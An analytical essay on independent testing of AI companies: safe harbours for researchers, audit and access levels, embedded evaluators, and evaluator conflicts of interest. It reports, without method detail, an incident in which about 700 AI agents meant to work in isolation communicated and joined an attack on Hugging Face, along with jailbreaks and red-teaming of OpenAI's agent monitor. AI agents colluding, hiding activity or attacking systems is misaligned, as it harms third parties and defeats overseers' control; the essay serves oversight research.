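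Developers would also accept anonymous reports and stay in contact with the reporter while they reproduced and fixed the flaw. Many developers offer only an ordinary company email address, which does not support this. Developers' bounties would cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security.

The most ambitious part of the plan is a Disclosure Coordination Center. Suppose a researcher finds a phrase that bypasses one chatbot's safeguards. The phrase may also work on rival models and on apps built with them, and the researcher has no practical way to identify every company affected. The centre would pass the report to the affected developers, hosting services and app makers, and to government agencies where relevant. The public would learn of the flaw later. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the delay and handle developers' requests for more time.

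The centre's role would resemble what CERT/CC does for software. Unlike the confidentiality rules in private bounties, it would also reduce the developer's control over the timetable. But the centre would need money, staff and the cooperation of competing companies, and the summary does not explain who would provide them.

### How far developers have moved

Before the 2024 proposal was public, OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". In *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, a shorter account of the proposal, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues treated OpenAI and Cohere as exceptions to the general lack of protection, but said it was still unclear which activities either company protected.

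Other changes are harder to find. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024. That June, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argued that the US Congress encouraged protection for security research but not yet for AI safety research. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, and that developers had been uneven in keeping their 2023 White House pledge to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. But the brief relied on the same review of seven companies, so it is weak evidence about what had changed in the intervening year.

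A broader comparison came in December 2025. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024, although many of the questions had changed. Three questions bear directly on independent researchers:

- whether the developer runs a public bounty that covers the model
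- whether it clearly defines a process for reporting flaws
- whether it discloses its policy on legal action against good-faith evaluators

OpenAI earned the index's point for disclosing enough about an AI bug bounty, and Anthropic did not. This may be because Anthropic's jailbreak bounties had been open only to invited or accepted participants. Anthropic scored at least as well as OpenAI on reporting and legal action. A company earns the legal point for publishing a policy, whether or not the policy protects anyone well. Five of the index's eight authors also worked on the 2024 proposal, so the index is not an independent endorsement of the proposal's priorities.

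Some of Anthropic's wording also remains a poor fit for safety research. In the policy CyberScoop quoted in 2026, good-faith testing has the "sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, and researchers may do only the minimum needed to prove it exists. That limit makes sense for a security bug, because one successful break-in proves the bug exists and further attempts could cause damage. But a researcher who wants to know how often a model gives bad advice has to ask it many times, as the 2025 flaw report recommends.

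### HackerOne's AI safe harbour, clause by clause

On 20 January 2026 HackerOne offered its customers a ready-made statement to address this problem, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. An organisation that adopts it declares that good-faith AI research is "authorized activity" and promises not to take hostile legal action over such research. The research must concern an AI system that the organisation owns or controls, and the researcher must report it while the programme is active. The wording does not make clear whether the statement protects a researcher who finds nothing to report or who publishes without telling the organisation.

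The organisation then exempts the research from any terms of use or usage policy that would interfere with it, though only "on a limited basis". It promises not to sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical protections. If someone else takes legal action, it will make it known that the research was in good faith, provided the researcher asks and the organisation has the information.

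The statement defines good-faith research as testing for a potential "flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome" in a way designed to avoid harm. This would cover testing the assistant that gives bad mental-health advice. HackerOne's older definition for software requires access "solely" for security research. The AI version drops that word, but it requires the researcher to use the findings primarily to make the system or its users safer or more secure. The artist's study of Midjourney might not qualify, since it would mainly benefit other artists rather than Midjourney's users.

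A researcher may fall outside the definition by, for example, demanding payment before revealing a finding, doing unnecessary damage, taking sensitive data or copying a system to build a competing product. The organisation invites researchers who are unsure to ask first.

The last clause excludes other companies' systems. Many apps run on another company's model. An app maker can protect someone who tests its own app, but it cannot authorise attacks on the supplier's model, and the supplier can still take action against the tester. Adoption also does not change the scope of the organisation's existing programme, so a bounty that lists only a website still does not cover the company's chatbot.

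In separate guidance, HackerOne advises organisations not to decide alone whether research was in good faith. The two sides should try to agree and, if they cannot, look to best practice. The guidance also says that organisations cannot withdraw protection retroactively. These principles address the complaint about "sole discretion", but they are not in the statement itself, and nobody is assigned to settle disputes.

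The statement also contains no express promise to keep accounts open. A researcher could argue that the exemption from the terms of use removes the grounds for a suspension, but the statement includes no right of appeal and no duty to restore an account. The statement is therefore close to the legal safe harbour of 2024 but offers little of the technical safe harbour.

It is less clear who has adopted the AI statement, because the launch announcement from HackerOne (2026) does not name any adopters. The announcement lists Anthropic as a customer, but customers have to choose the statement separately. Organisations that adopt it get a badge on their programme page, and only HackerOne's staff can then switch the protection off. HackerOne describes its 2022 safe harbour for ordinary security research as widely adopted.

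### Attackers, dangerous outputs and the cost of sorting reports

The legal promise would protect only people who followed the disclosure rules, so it would be of little use to an attacker who claimed to be a researcher. Someone who sold a jailbreak, or used it against other people, would not be protected.

The technical safe harbour is riskier than the legal one. A court can examine a researcher's conduct months later, but an account left open in the meantime can keep producing harmful material, which cannot be taken back. Advance registration reduces this danger but excludes people without an institution. Longpre and colleagues accept that the trade-off needs more empirical study and that others may weigh it differently.

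Even an honest researcher who tests whether a model will help make a chemical weapon could come away with a usable answer. Developers can set stricter rules for the most dangerous exploits, and criminal law still applies. These measures discourage publication, but the researcher still has the answer and might lose control of it. For weapons research, invited testing under tight rules seems safer.

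A developer could exclude a short list of weapons topics and still protect research on all other flaws. Most of the safe harbours in the 2024 survey instead covered little beyond security and some privacy problems.

The cost of sorting reports is a more ordinary problem. Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* reports that the security company has received 7,091 submissions since opening its public bounty in December 2017 and has paid for 1,343 of them, or about 19%. The rewards came to $599,695, excluding the staff time spent checking submissions. Some of the unpaid reports may still have been valid, since bounty programmes often refuse duplicates and flaws outside their scope. Reports of flaws in AI systems could take longer to check, because staff may have to repeat a prompt many times and then decide whether the answer breaks a policy.

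A standard report form that includes a measured failure rate would remove some of that work, and a central office could combine duplicates. A safe harbour also does not oblige a company to pay for reports, since the company can promise not to sue or suspend researchers without opening a bounty. Cost is therefore relevant to how generous a reporting programme should be, but it is a much weaker argument against legal protection.

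Neither promise gives researchers more access than the public has. From the outside, it can be hard to tell whether a filter, the model or the website blocked an answer. Researchers may also need the model without its safety training, or a fixed version that stays available long enough for them to repeat a test. Longpre and colleagues regard the technical safe harbour as a precondition for earlier and deeper access, but under their proposal the developer would still decide whether to grant that access.

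## The case for outside auditors with guaranteed access

A safe harbour protects people who test the public product, but much of an AI company's safety depends on things the public cannot reach, such as unreleased models and internal decisions. Commissioned testers see some of these, on terms the developer sets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a detailed case for a third arrangement, which would give outside auditors deep access under fixed rules of independence.

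They define such an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would use non-public information for both. Several authors work for organisations that already assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work if developers adopted the plan.

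### Auditing the company as well as the model

An auditor who assesses one model correctly can still misjudge the company that made it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways to make one. Developers run many models at once, and their internal tools may have wider permissions than the public product, so a good result for the best-known model is weak evidence about the rest. A developer can also change a filter or add a tool after the test. Parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may cause harm once software lets it take long chains of actions. Lastly, a company may protect its public service well but not its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards.

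The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began in a setup that a researcher with an ordinary account could not have tested. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), most of the OpenAI agents it studied ran on an internal model.

Auditors would examine a developer's models, its computing hardware and its governance, including who approves releases and whether staff cut corners. Unexplained computing use in the hardware records might point to an unannounced training run. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of checking only the ones the company prefers. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions, and its board would get the full report even if the public got a redacted one.

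Auditors would also have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard contract terms would stop a company from shopping for a lenient auditor, and people moving between the industry and audit firms, in either direction, would face a cooling-off period. Brundage and colleagues also want alternatives to payment by the audited company. They propose a non-profit body to hold auditors to account, like the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

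### Four levels of assurance

The same proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify. Its AI Assurance Levels (AALs) run from a short study of one system to continuous verification of a whole company.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Feasibility, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a small number of months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
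| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals; samples of training logs; records of computing use, past incidents and release decisions; interviews across departments | Expected by early to mid-2026, given investment in methods and in protecting trade secrets |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full internals of all models, more monitoring, and authority to examine any area of concern | Not yet feasible |
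| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers, whose models are no more than a year behind the best. They set AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. An AAL-2 auditor would rerun a sample of the developer's tests to check whether staff ran them as described, and would compare statistical signatures to confirm that the audited model is the one customers use.

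Auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception. AAL-3 and AAL-4 address deception, and auditors at AAL-4 should be able to rule out any that is large enough to matter. The audits that companies could undergo soon would therefore still depend partly on the company's honesty, which is a serious limitation for people who want audits because they distrust the company.

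### How much access is enough

AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. One requirement is "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated" (quoted in Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*).

Under this wording, the access an evaluator needs depends on the claim being tested, so testing a model's refusals may require less access than testing what the model could do without them. Charnock and colleagues object that neither AEF-1 nor the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies when each kind of access is necessary. The EU code asks its signatories to give evaluators "appropriate" access. A developer and an evaluator could both accept either text and still disagree about how much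 access the developer should provide.

To make such disagreements easier to settle, Charnock and colleagues separate access to the model, information about it and time to test it. They combine the first two into three access levels:

- **AL1:** evaluators can put questions to the model and see its answers, sometimes with its reasoning, but they get minimal information about how it works. This might suit a minor update.
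- **AL2:** evaluators also see some of the model's internals and get substantial information. This might suit a release with a significant jump in ability.
- **AL3:** evaluators can examine all the internals, train the model further and get comprehensive information. This might suit a much more capable model, or a case where the decision to release depends on the result.

An evaluator with partial internal access can, for example, see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next piece of text, and use it to calculate how likely a right answer is without asking the same question many times. An evaluator with full access can train the model to attempt tasks it would normally refuse.

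Outside evaluators get anywhere from no time to more than 20 working days to test a model before release. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. More time lets evaluators design new tests and fix faulty ones, but it also takes up the developer's staff time and can delay the release.

Deeper access also creates risks for the developer. An evaluator can use the probabilities to work out details of a model's design, and a dishonest one could use a model without safeguards to plan a cyber attack. Even an honest evaluator who works for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. Outside organisations can be attacked too. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and had later probed its infrastructure, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information.

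Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and interfaces that let an evaluator analyse a model without receiving a copy. The developer still needs staff to run these measures and may have few people with the right experience.

The access levels describe what an evaluator can use, while the assurance levels describe how far to trust an audit's conclusions. A team with AL3 access for one week might learn a lot about a model without learning anything about how the company decides whether to release it.

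### Privacy for the evaluator

Evaluators also have secrets to protect, and Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that existing methods of giving access rarely take this into account.

Let P_M be the information that a model's developer wants to keep private, and R_M the information it requires from the evaluator. Let P_E be the information that the evaluator wants to keep private, and R_E the information it requires from the developer. A privacy problem exists if either side needs something the other wants to withhold. The problem is mutual if P_M ∩ R_E and P_E ∩ R_M are both non-empty. For example, an evaluator may need a model without safeguards, which the developer would prefer not to share. The developer may also want to watch how the evaluator uses that model, which would reveal the test questions.

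Evaluators have good reasons to hide those questions from developers. If the questions enter a developer's training data, a later model may do well because it has seen the answers. An evaluator who tests through the developer's service has to send the developer the questions. Bucknall and colleagues point out that, for this reason, the team behind the ARC-AGI reasoning test tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of problems and withheld its fully private set. Questions about cyber attacks may also contain dangerous information. Even a developer who knows only the scoring method could build a model to score well without making it safer.

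The developer can also undermine a test by giving evaluators a different version of the model from the one customers use. A unique identifier for each version would help without revealing the model's design, if evaluators could trust it.

One technical solution is the secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that can process data without exposing it to the machine's owner. In principle, an evaluator could use one to run private questions on a private model without either side seeing the other's material. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools need to become more efficient and easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale.

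### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows in detail what outsiders could obtain without guaranteed access. OpenAI agreed to it on 29 July 2026, the day after METR published a proposal for such investigations. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, a non-profit concerned with loss of human control over AI, worked at OpenAI's premises. They had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to examine more data and run more experiments, for a total of six days.

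METR took no payment, in line with its standard policy, but used roughly $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. It ran much of its analysis on one of those models. Bucknall and colleagues worry about this kind of dependence on a developer's service.

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration and whether the evaluation itself had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement left out whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. A company-wide audit would have to cover those subjects. The Decoder reported that METR has acknowledged a full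 investigation, including root causes, could take weeks or months.

The investigators had substantial access within those limits. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers.

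The return visits improved the findings. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR noted that its data was incomplete, OpenAI used a simple search for agents that had used the main message board to add 1,196 transcripts. METR learned only on the third visit that a term it had taken for a phase of the agents' project was an agent's name. It concluded that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. There was so much material that the investigators had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable".

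OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report except a high-level account of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so METR paraphrased others. METR stated that it had marked every place where OpenAI removed something important to its conclusions. METR also changed some emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments. It admitted that worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future had affected its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its substantive conclusions.

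The investigation does not fit any one assurance level well. The interviews and incident records resemble AAL-2, but the team spent only six days on site, less than the few weeks typical of AAL-1. The investigation also depended on OpenAI's willingness to invite the team back.

### Promises since September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. The evaluators would have access similar to an employee's and could follow a model's development instead of testing it only before release.

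The White House accord of 29 September was less specific. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a document whose steps included working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The document indicated that regulation would not follow for now. Because the steps are voluntary, an evaluator that a company turned away could not use the accord to demand access, as it might under a law that gave auditors that right.

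Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic's own criteria include financial and operational independence from the company, which is hard to reconcile with its ties to Accenture.

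The arrangement with METR is stronger. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that, as of 15 October, six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. The six cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. According to Clubic, Anthropic fears that evaluators who also work for other companies might leak the architecture, but says it will generally try to share such details when the need is great enough. METR's other researchers cannot see the embedded team's work.

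Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions within narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what was redacted. Earlier reviews did not always examine what Anthropic withheld. For example, the company's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on non-public evidence, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

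Other evaluators get less access from Anthropic, which is developing three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute. METR is in the top tier, which adds employee-like access.

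OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms and concludes that they fall short of Altman's pledge. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models might secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests, but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

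Apollo's publication terms are better than those in the supplier contract OpenAI published in 2025. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined.

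Even so, the work covers selected subjects for a limited time. According to thezvi, the evaluators cannot access OpenAI's internal chat and may speak only to certain people, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

METR had asked developers to allow private staff interviews, and a dispute at OpenAI makes the restriction on interviews more troubling. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account. Whichever side is right, evaluators learn less if employees think that talking could get them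 fired.

### Whom the evaluations serve

Critics argue that evaluation mainly serves the companies being evaluated. Developers choose the evaluators and limit the questions, then cite the results as evidence that their models are safe. They can also present voluntary evaluation as a reason not to regulate. CNBC reports that critics compare this to asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis, or letting drug companies sell medicines without regulatory clearance. According to Reuters, AI companies promote outside evaluators as a way to develop the technology safely without slowing it down.

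Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to draw conclusions beyond the settings in which evaluators tested a model. A favourable report may reassure the public about situations that nobody examined.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. Bank examiners also enter on a regulator's authority, whereas METR entered at Anthropic's invitation.

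Supporters can answer that outsiders have already produced findings unflattering to the companies. METR published the scale of the Hugging Face attack. In October, METR also reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new weaknesses. Such work can help both the developer and the public, since OpenAI needs to know about the weaknesses to fix them.

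Brundage and colleagues share some of the critics' fears and warn that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". In response, they propose a stricter regime with accredited auditors, reports that state their assurance level and government contracts that require audits.

The reply is convincing about the value of individual investigations, but the developer can still leave awkward questions out of scope. METR's admission about its drafting is good evidence for the critics because METR is describing pressure on its own work. The admission also supports guaranteed access, since auditors would have less reason to soften their reports if the developer could not turn them away next time.

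## Does being paid or admitted by the developer bias the findings?

A tester can mislead readers without publishing anything false, by leaving out an awkward result or never examining the part of a system most likely to fail. Conflicts of interest make such omissions more likely, because a tester who depends on the developer for money, access or future work has a reason to report less. A security firm that publicises flaws in AI systems while selling protection against them has a reason to exaggerate those flaws.

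A tester that refuses a developer's money can still depend on the developer for access to its models. METR runs on donations and refuses even those from employees of the leading AI companies, but it still uses free model access that developers provide. Apollo Research, by contrast, generally asks developers for a fair market rate because it wants evaluation to grow into an established industry (*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025). Under the same norms, it refuses work whose payment depends on the outcome. Apart from its evaluation contracts, it takes no grants or investments from the companies it evaluates, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluation.

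These rules deal with money, but a developer can still decline to show either organisation its next model. Government testers are in a similar position. UK AISI does not need OpenAI's money, but it tests OpenAI's models under a voluntary agreement.

### Where bias can enter a test

A developer that wants a favourable report can get one from honest testers by repeatedly inviting those whose methods or interests happen to suit it. Outsiders can seldom tell whether this has happened because, as Brundage and colleagues note, developers usually grant deeper access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They add that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

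Limited access can narrow what a test covers even if the developer forbids no questions. In November 2025 METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, to judge whether further development might soon produce models that could speed up AI research more than tenfold or keep themselves running outside human control. METR left out general sabotage of the developer's own work, which it had covered for GPT-5, partly because a convincing assessment might require much deeper cooperation from the developer. It also relied on OpenAI's statements that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that OpenAI knew of no evidence against METR's core results. METR listed these statements and said it had not verified them.

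A dated log of the same evaluation shows how little time a tester may have. METR received an early version of the model on 4 November and a newer one on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that the newer version was final. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected that version and that it should ideally rerun its tests. It sent OpenAI a draft report two days later. The log shows that METR had to repeat work on OpenAI's release schedule, but it contains no evidence that OpenAI caused the delay on purpose. One log also cannot establish that testing time has shrunk, as the unnamed testers in the TechBriefly report complained.

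A developer that reviews a report before publication can remove findings from it. A tester who hopes for another contract, another invitation or a job may never write a finding down in the first place. This kind of bias is the hardest to detect because there is no deleted passage to find.

### How much a clean report is worth

A simple calculation shows how much withheld findings matter. Suppose that, before any test, the probability that a system has a certain serious flaw is 0.5. A test finds the flaw with probability 0.6 if it is there, and never raises a false alarm. A "clean" report is one that mentions no flaw.

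If the tester publishes everything, a clean report means either that the system has no flaw (probability 0.5) or that it has the flaw and the test missed it (probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2). The probability that the system has the flaw, given a clean report, is therefore 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.29.

If half of the adverse findings never reach the public and the published reports look clean instead, there is a third way to get a clean report, with probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15. The probability of a flaw after a clean report becomes 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.5), or about 0.41. A reader who knows about the withholding should therefore lower their estimate by 9 percentage points after a clean report, but a reader who doesn't know will still lower it by 21.

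More generally, let p be the starting probability of a flaw, d the chance that the test finds it and w the share of adverse findings withheld. The probability of a flaw after a clean report is

p(1 − d(1 − w)) / [p(1 − d(1 − w)) + (1 − p)].

| Case, with p = 0.5 | d | w | Probability of a flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | 0.6 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Half of adverse findings withheld | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
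| Full publication of a weaker test | 0.3 | 0 | 0.41 |
| All adverse findings withheld | 0.6 | 1 | 0.50 |

Halving the test's chance of finding the flaw has the same effect on what readers learn as withholding half the findings. An honest tester with too little time can therefore leave readers as poorly informed as a censored one. A contract that guarantees free publication but allows three days for the work may be no better than one that allows enough time but restricts publication.

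The calculation also assumes that when a developer withholds a finding, the report is still published and shows no flaw. A developer might instead block the whole report. If the public knew about the test in advance and developers blocked only bad results, readers could infer from a missing report that the test had found a flaw. They couldn't do so if they had never heard of the test, which is a good reason to announce outside tests before they start. Real reports also go missing for innocent reasons, however, so a missing report wouldn't prove that there was a flaw.

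In this example, adverse findings that are published keep their full value as evidence, however many others the developer suppresses. A tester who depends on the developer is therefore more believable when reporting adverse findings than favorable ones. How much to discount the favorable findings depends on w, which nobody outside the companies can observe directly. Researchers have measured something close to w in another industry.

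### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit yearly environmental audits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

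Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state regulator. Their trial lasted two years and covered 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system that made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
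- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor's.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

Towards the end of the trial, the colleges also made unannounced visits to plants still under the old system, without telling auditors that this might happen. This let the researchers compare what auditors had reported with what the plants were emitting.

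Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they presumably drew less attention than much lower readings would have. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The plants responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings normally vary), and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

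Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that pay for accuracy helped in the second year. They argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, if plants still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even when someone checks a sample of their readings.

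OpenAI's promise that no payment depends on results covers only a small part of this package. OpenAI still chooses the assessors, and no outside body routinely repeats a random sample of their tests. But applying the 29% figure to AI would be a mistake. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to other sectors, and the Gujarat auditors were in an unusually bad position. They competed on price to produce a form that the regulator reviewed mostly as a formality. METR and Apollo publish under their own names for expert readers, and would lose much of their value to everyone, including developers, if those readers stopped believing them. The finding that the same people reported differently when their incentives changed does carry over, so an evaluator's good character is not enough to settle concerns about its incentives.

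Research on credit ratings offers related evidence. Strobl and Xia (2011), cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared the ratings that two agencies gave the same companies. The rated companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the rated companies plausibly had more business at stake.

### Why bug bounties suit the vendor

Bug bounties avoid part of the problem because they pay participants only for the flaws they report. But the company still decides how many people to invite and when to release the product. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) uses game theory to study these decisions. In its model, ethical and malicious hackers look for the same software flaws, and a higher bounty makes the ethical hackers work harder, so they are more likely to find a severe flaw first.

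In a 2025 version of the paper, Gal-Or and colleagues conclude that a bounty raises the vendor's expected profit when the rewards to ethical and malicious hackers are comparable after allowing for each group's effort. The best number of hackers for the vendor to invite rises with the expected number of attackers but always stays below it. Bounties also encourage earlier, riskier software releases. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* presents another model, in which a bounty draws some potential attackers into reporting flaws instead. In this model, a bounty can be worthwhile for the company even if the hackers are inefficient at finding flaws, but additional participants may make it less attractive.

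Both results concern how much testing a company arranges and how it uses that testing. Neither implies that bounty hunters hide what they find. A company that makes both choices to maximise profit may stop inviting people well before the public would want it to, or may launch sooner because it ran a bounty. These are theoretical results about software vendors, so they don't show how far AI developers behave this way. They do suggest that a company stating "our bounty found no universal jailbreak" should also report the number of participants, the hours they spent and any change it made to its release date.

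### FrontierMath and the missing disclosure

The owner of a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, can influence results without changing any report. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI announced in November 2024. Epoch AI reported that models such as GPT-4 and Gemini solved less than 2% of them. OpenAI's o3 model scored slightly over 25% when the company demonstrated it soon afterwards, according to Fortune (2025).

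OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them and had access to most of the solutions. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to publicly disclose the company's involvement. It asked before the November announcement and received permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. It then disclosed the partnership but did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them.

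The fuller account came after an Epoch AI contractor complained that mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about OpenAI's role. The contract did not prevent Epoch AI from telling them that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and Epoch AI accepted that it should have communicated with them more systematically. Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, wrote in a reply to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems.

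None of this is evidence that OpenAI broke that agreement or that o3's score was inflated. But outsiders cannot check a verbal promise about training data, and people who read about the score in December could not allow for OpenAI's access because they did not know about it. Epoch AI's remedy was to prepare 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Epoch AI can also test any company's models on the commissioned problems and publish the results freely, which is more freedom than OpenAI's supplier contract gives testers of unreleased models.

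Epoch AI had approached several possible funders before it reached an agreement with OpenAI, so without OpenAI's funding the benchmark might have been smaller or might not have existed. A ban on developer funding would have avoided the conflict of interest but carried that risk. Disclosing the funding at the start and keeping a larger set of solutions hidden would have dealt with most of the conflict, with much less risk to the benchmark.

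### What METR published under OpenAI's review

METR said that OpenAI's review did not change the conclusions of METR's 2025 report on GPT-5. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what METR had redacted: details of the checklist of assurances it had requested from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had shared with the company.

Readers cannot see these passages, so they have to take METR's word that the passages did not matter to its conclusions. In its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, METR explains that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was about confidentiality and intellectual property. OpenAI describes its reviews as also covering factual accuracy, which gives the company more room to object. Legally, OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public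 information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluations as robust formal oversight.

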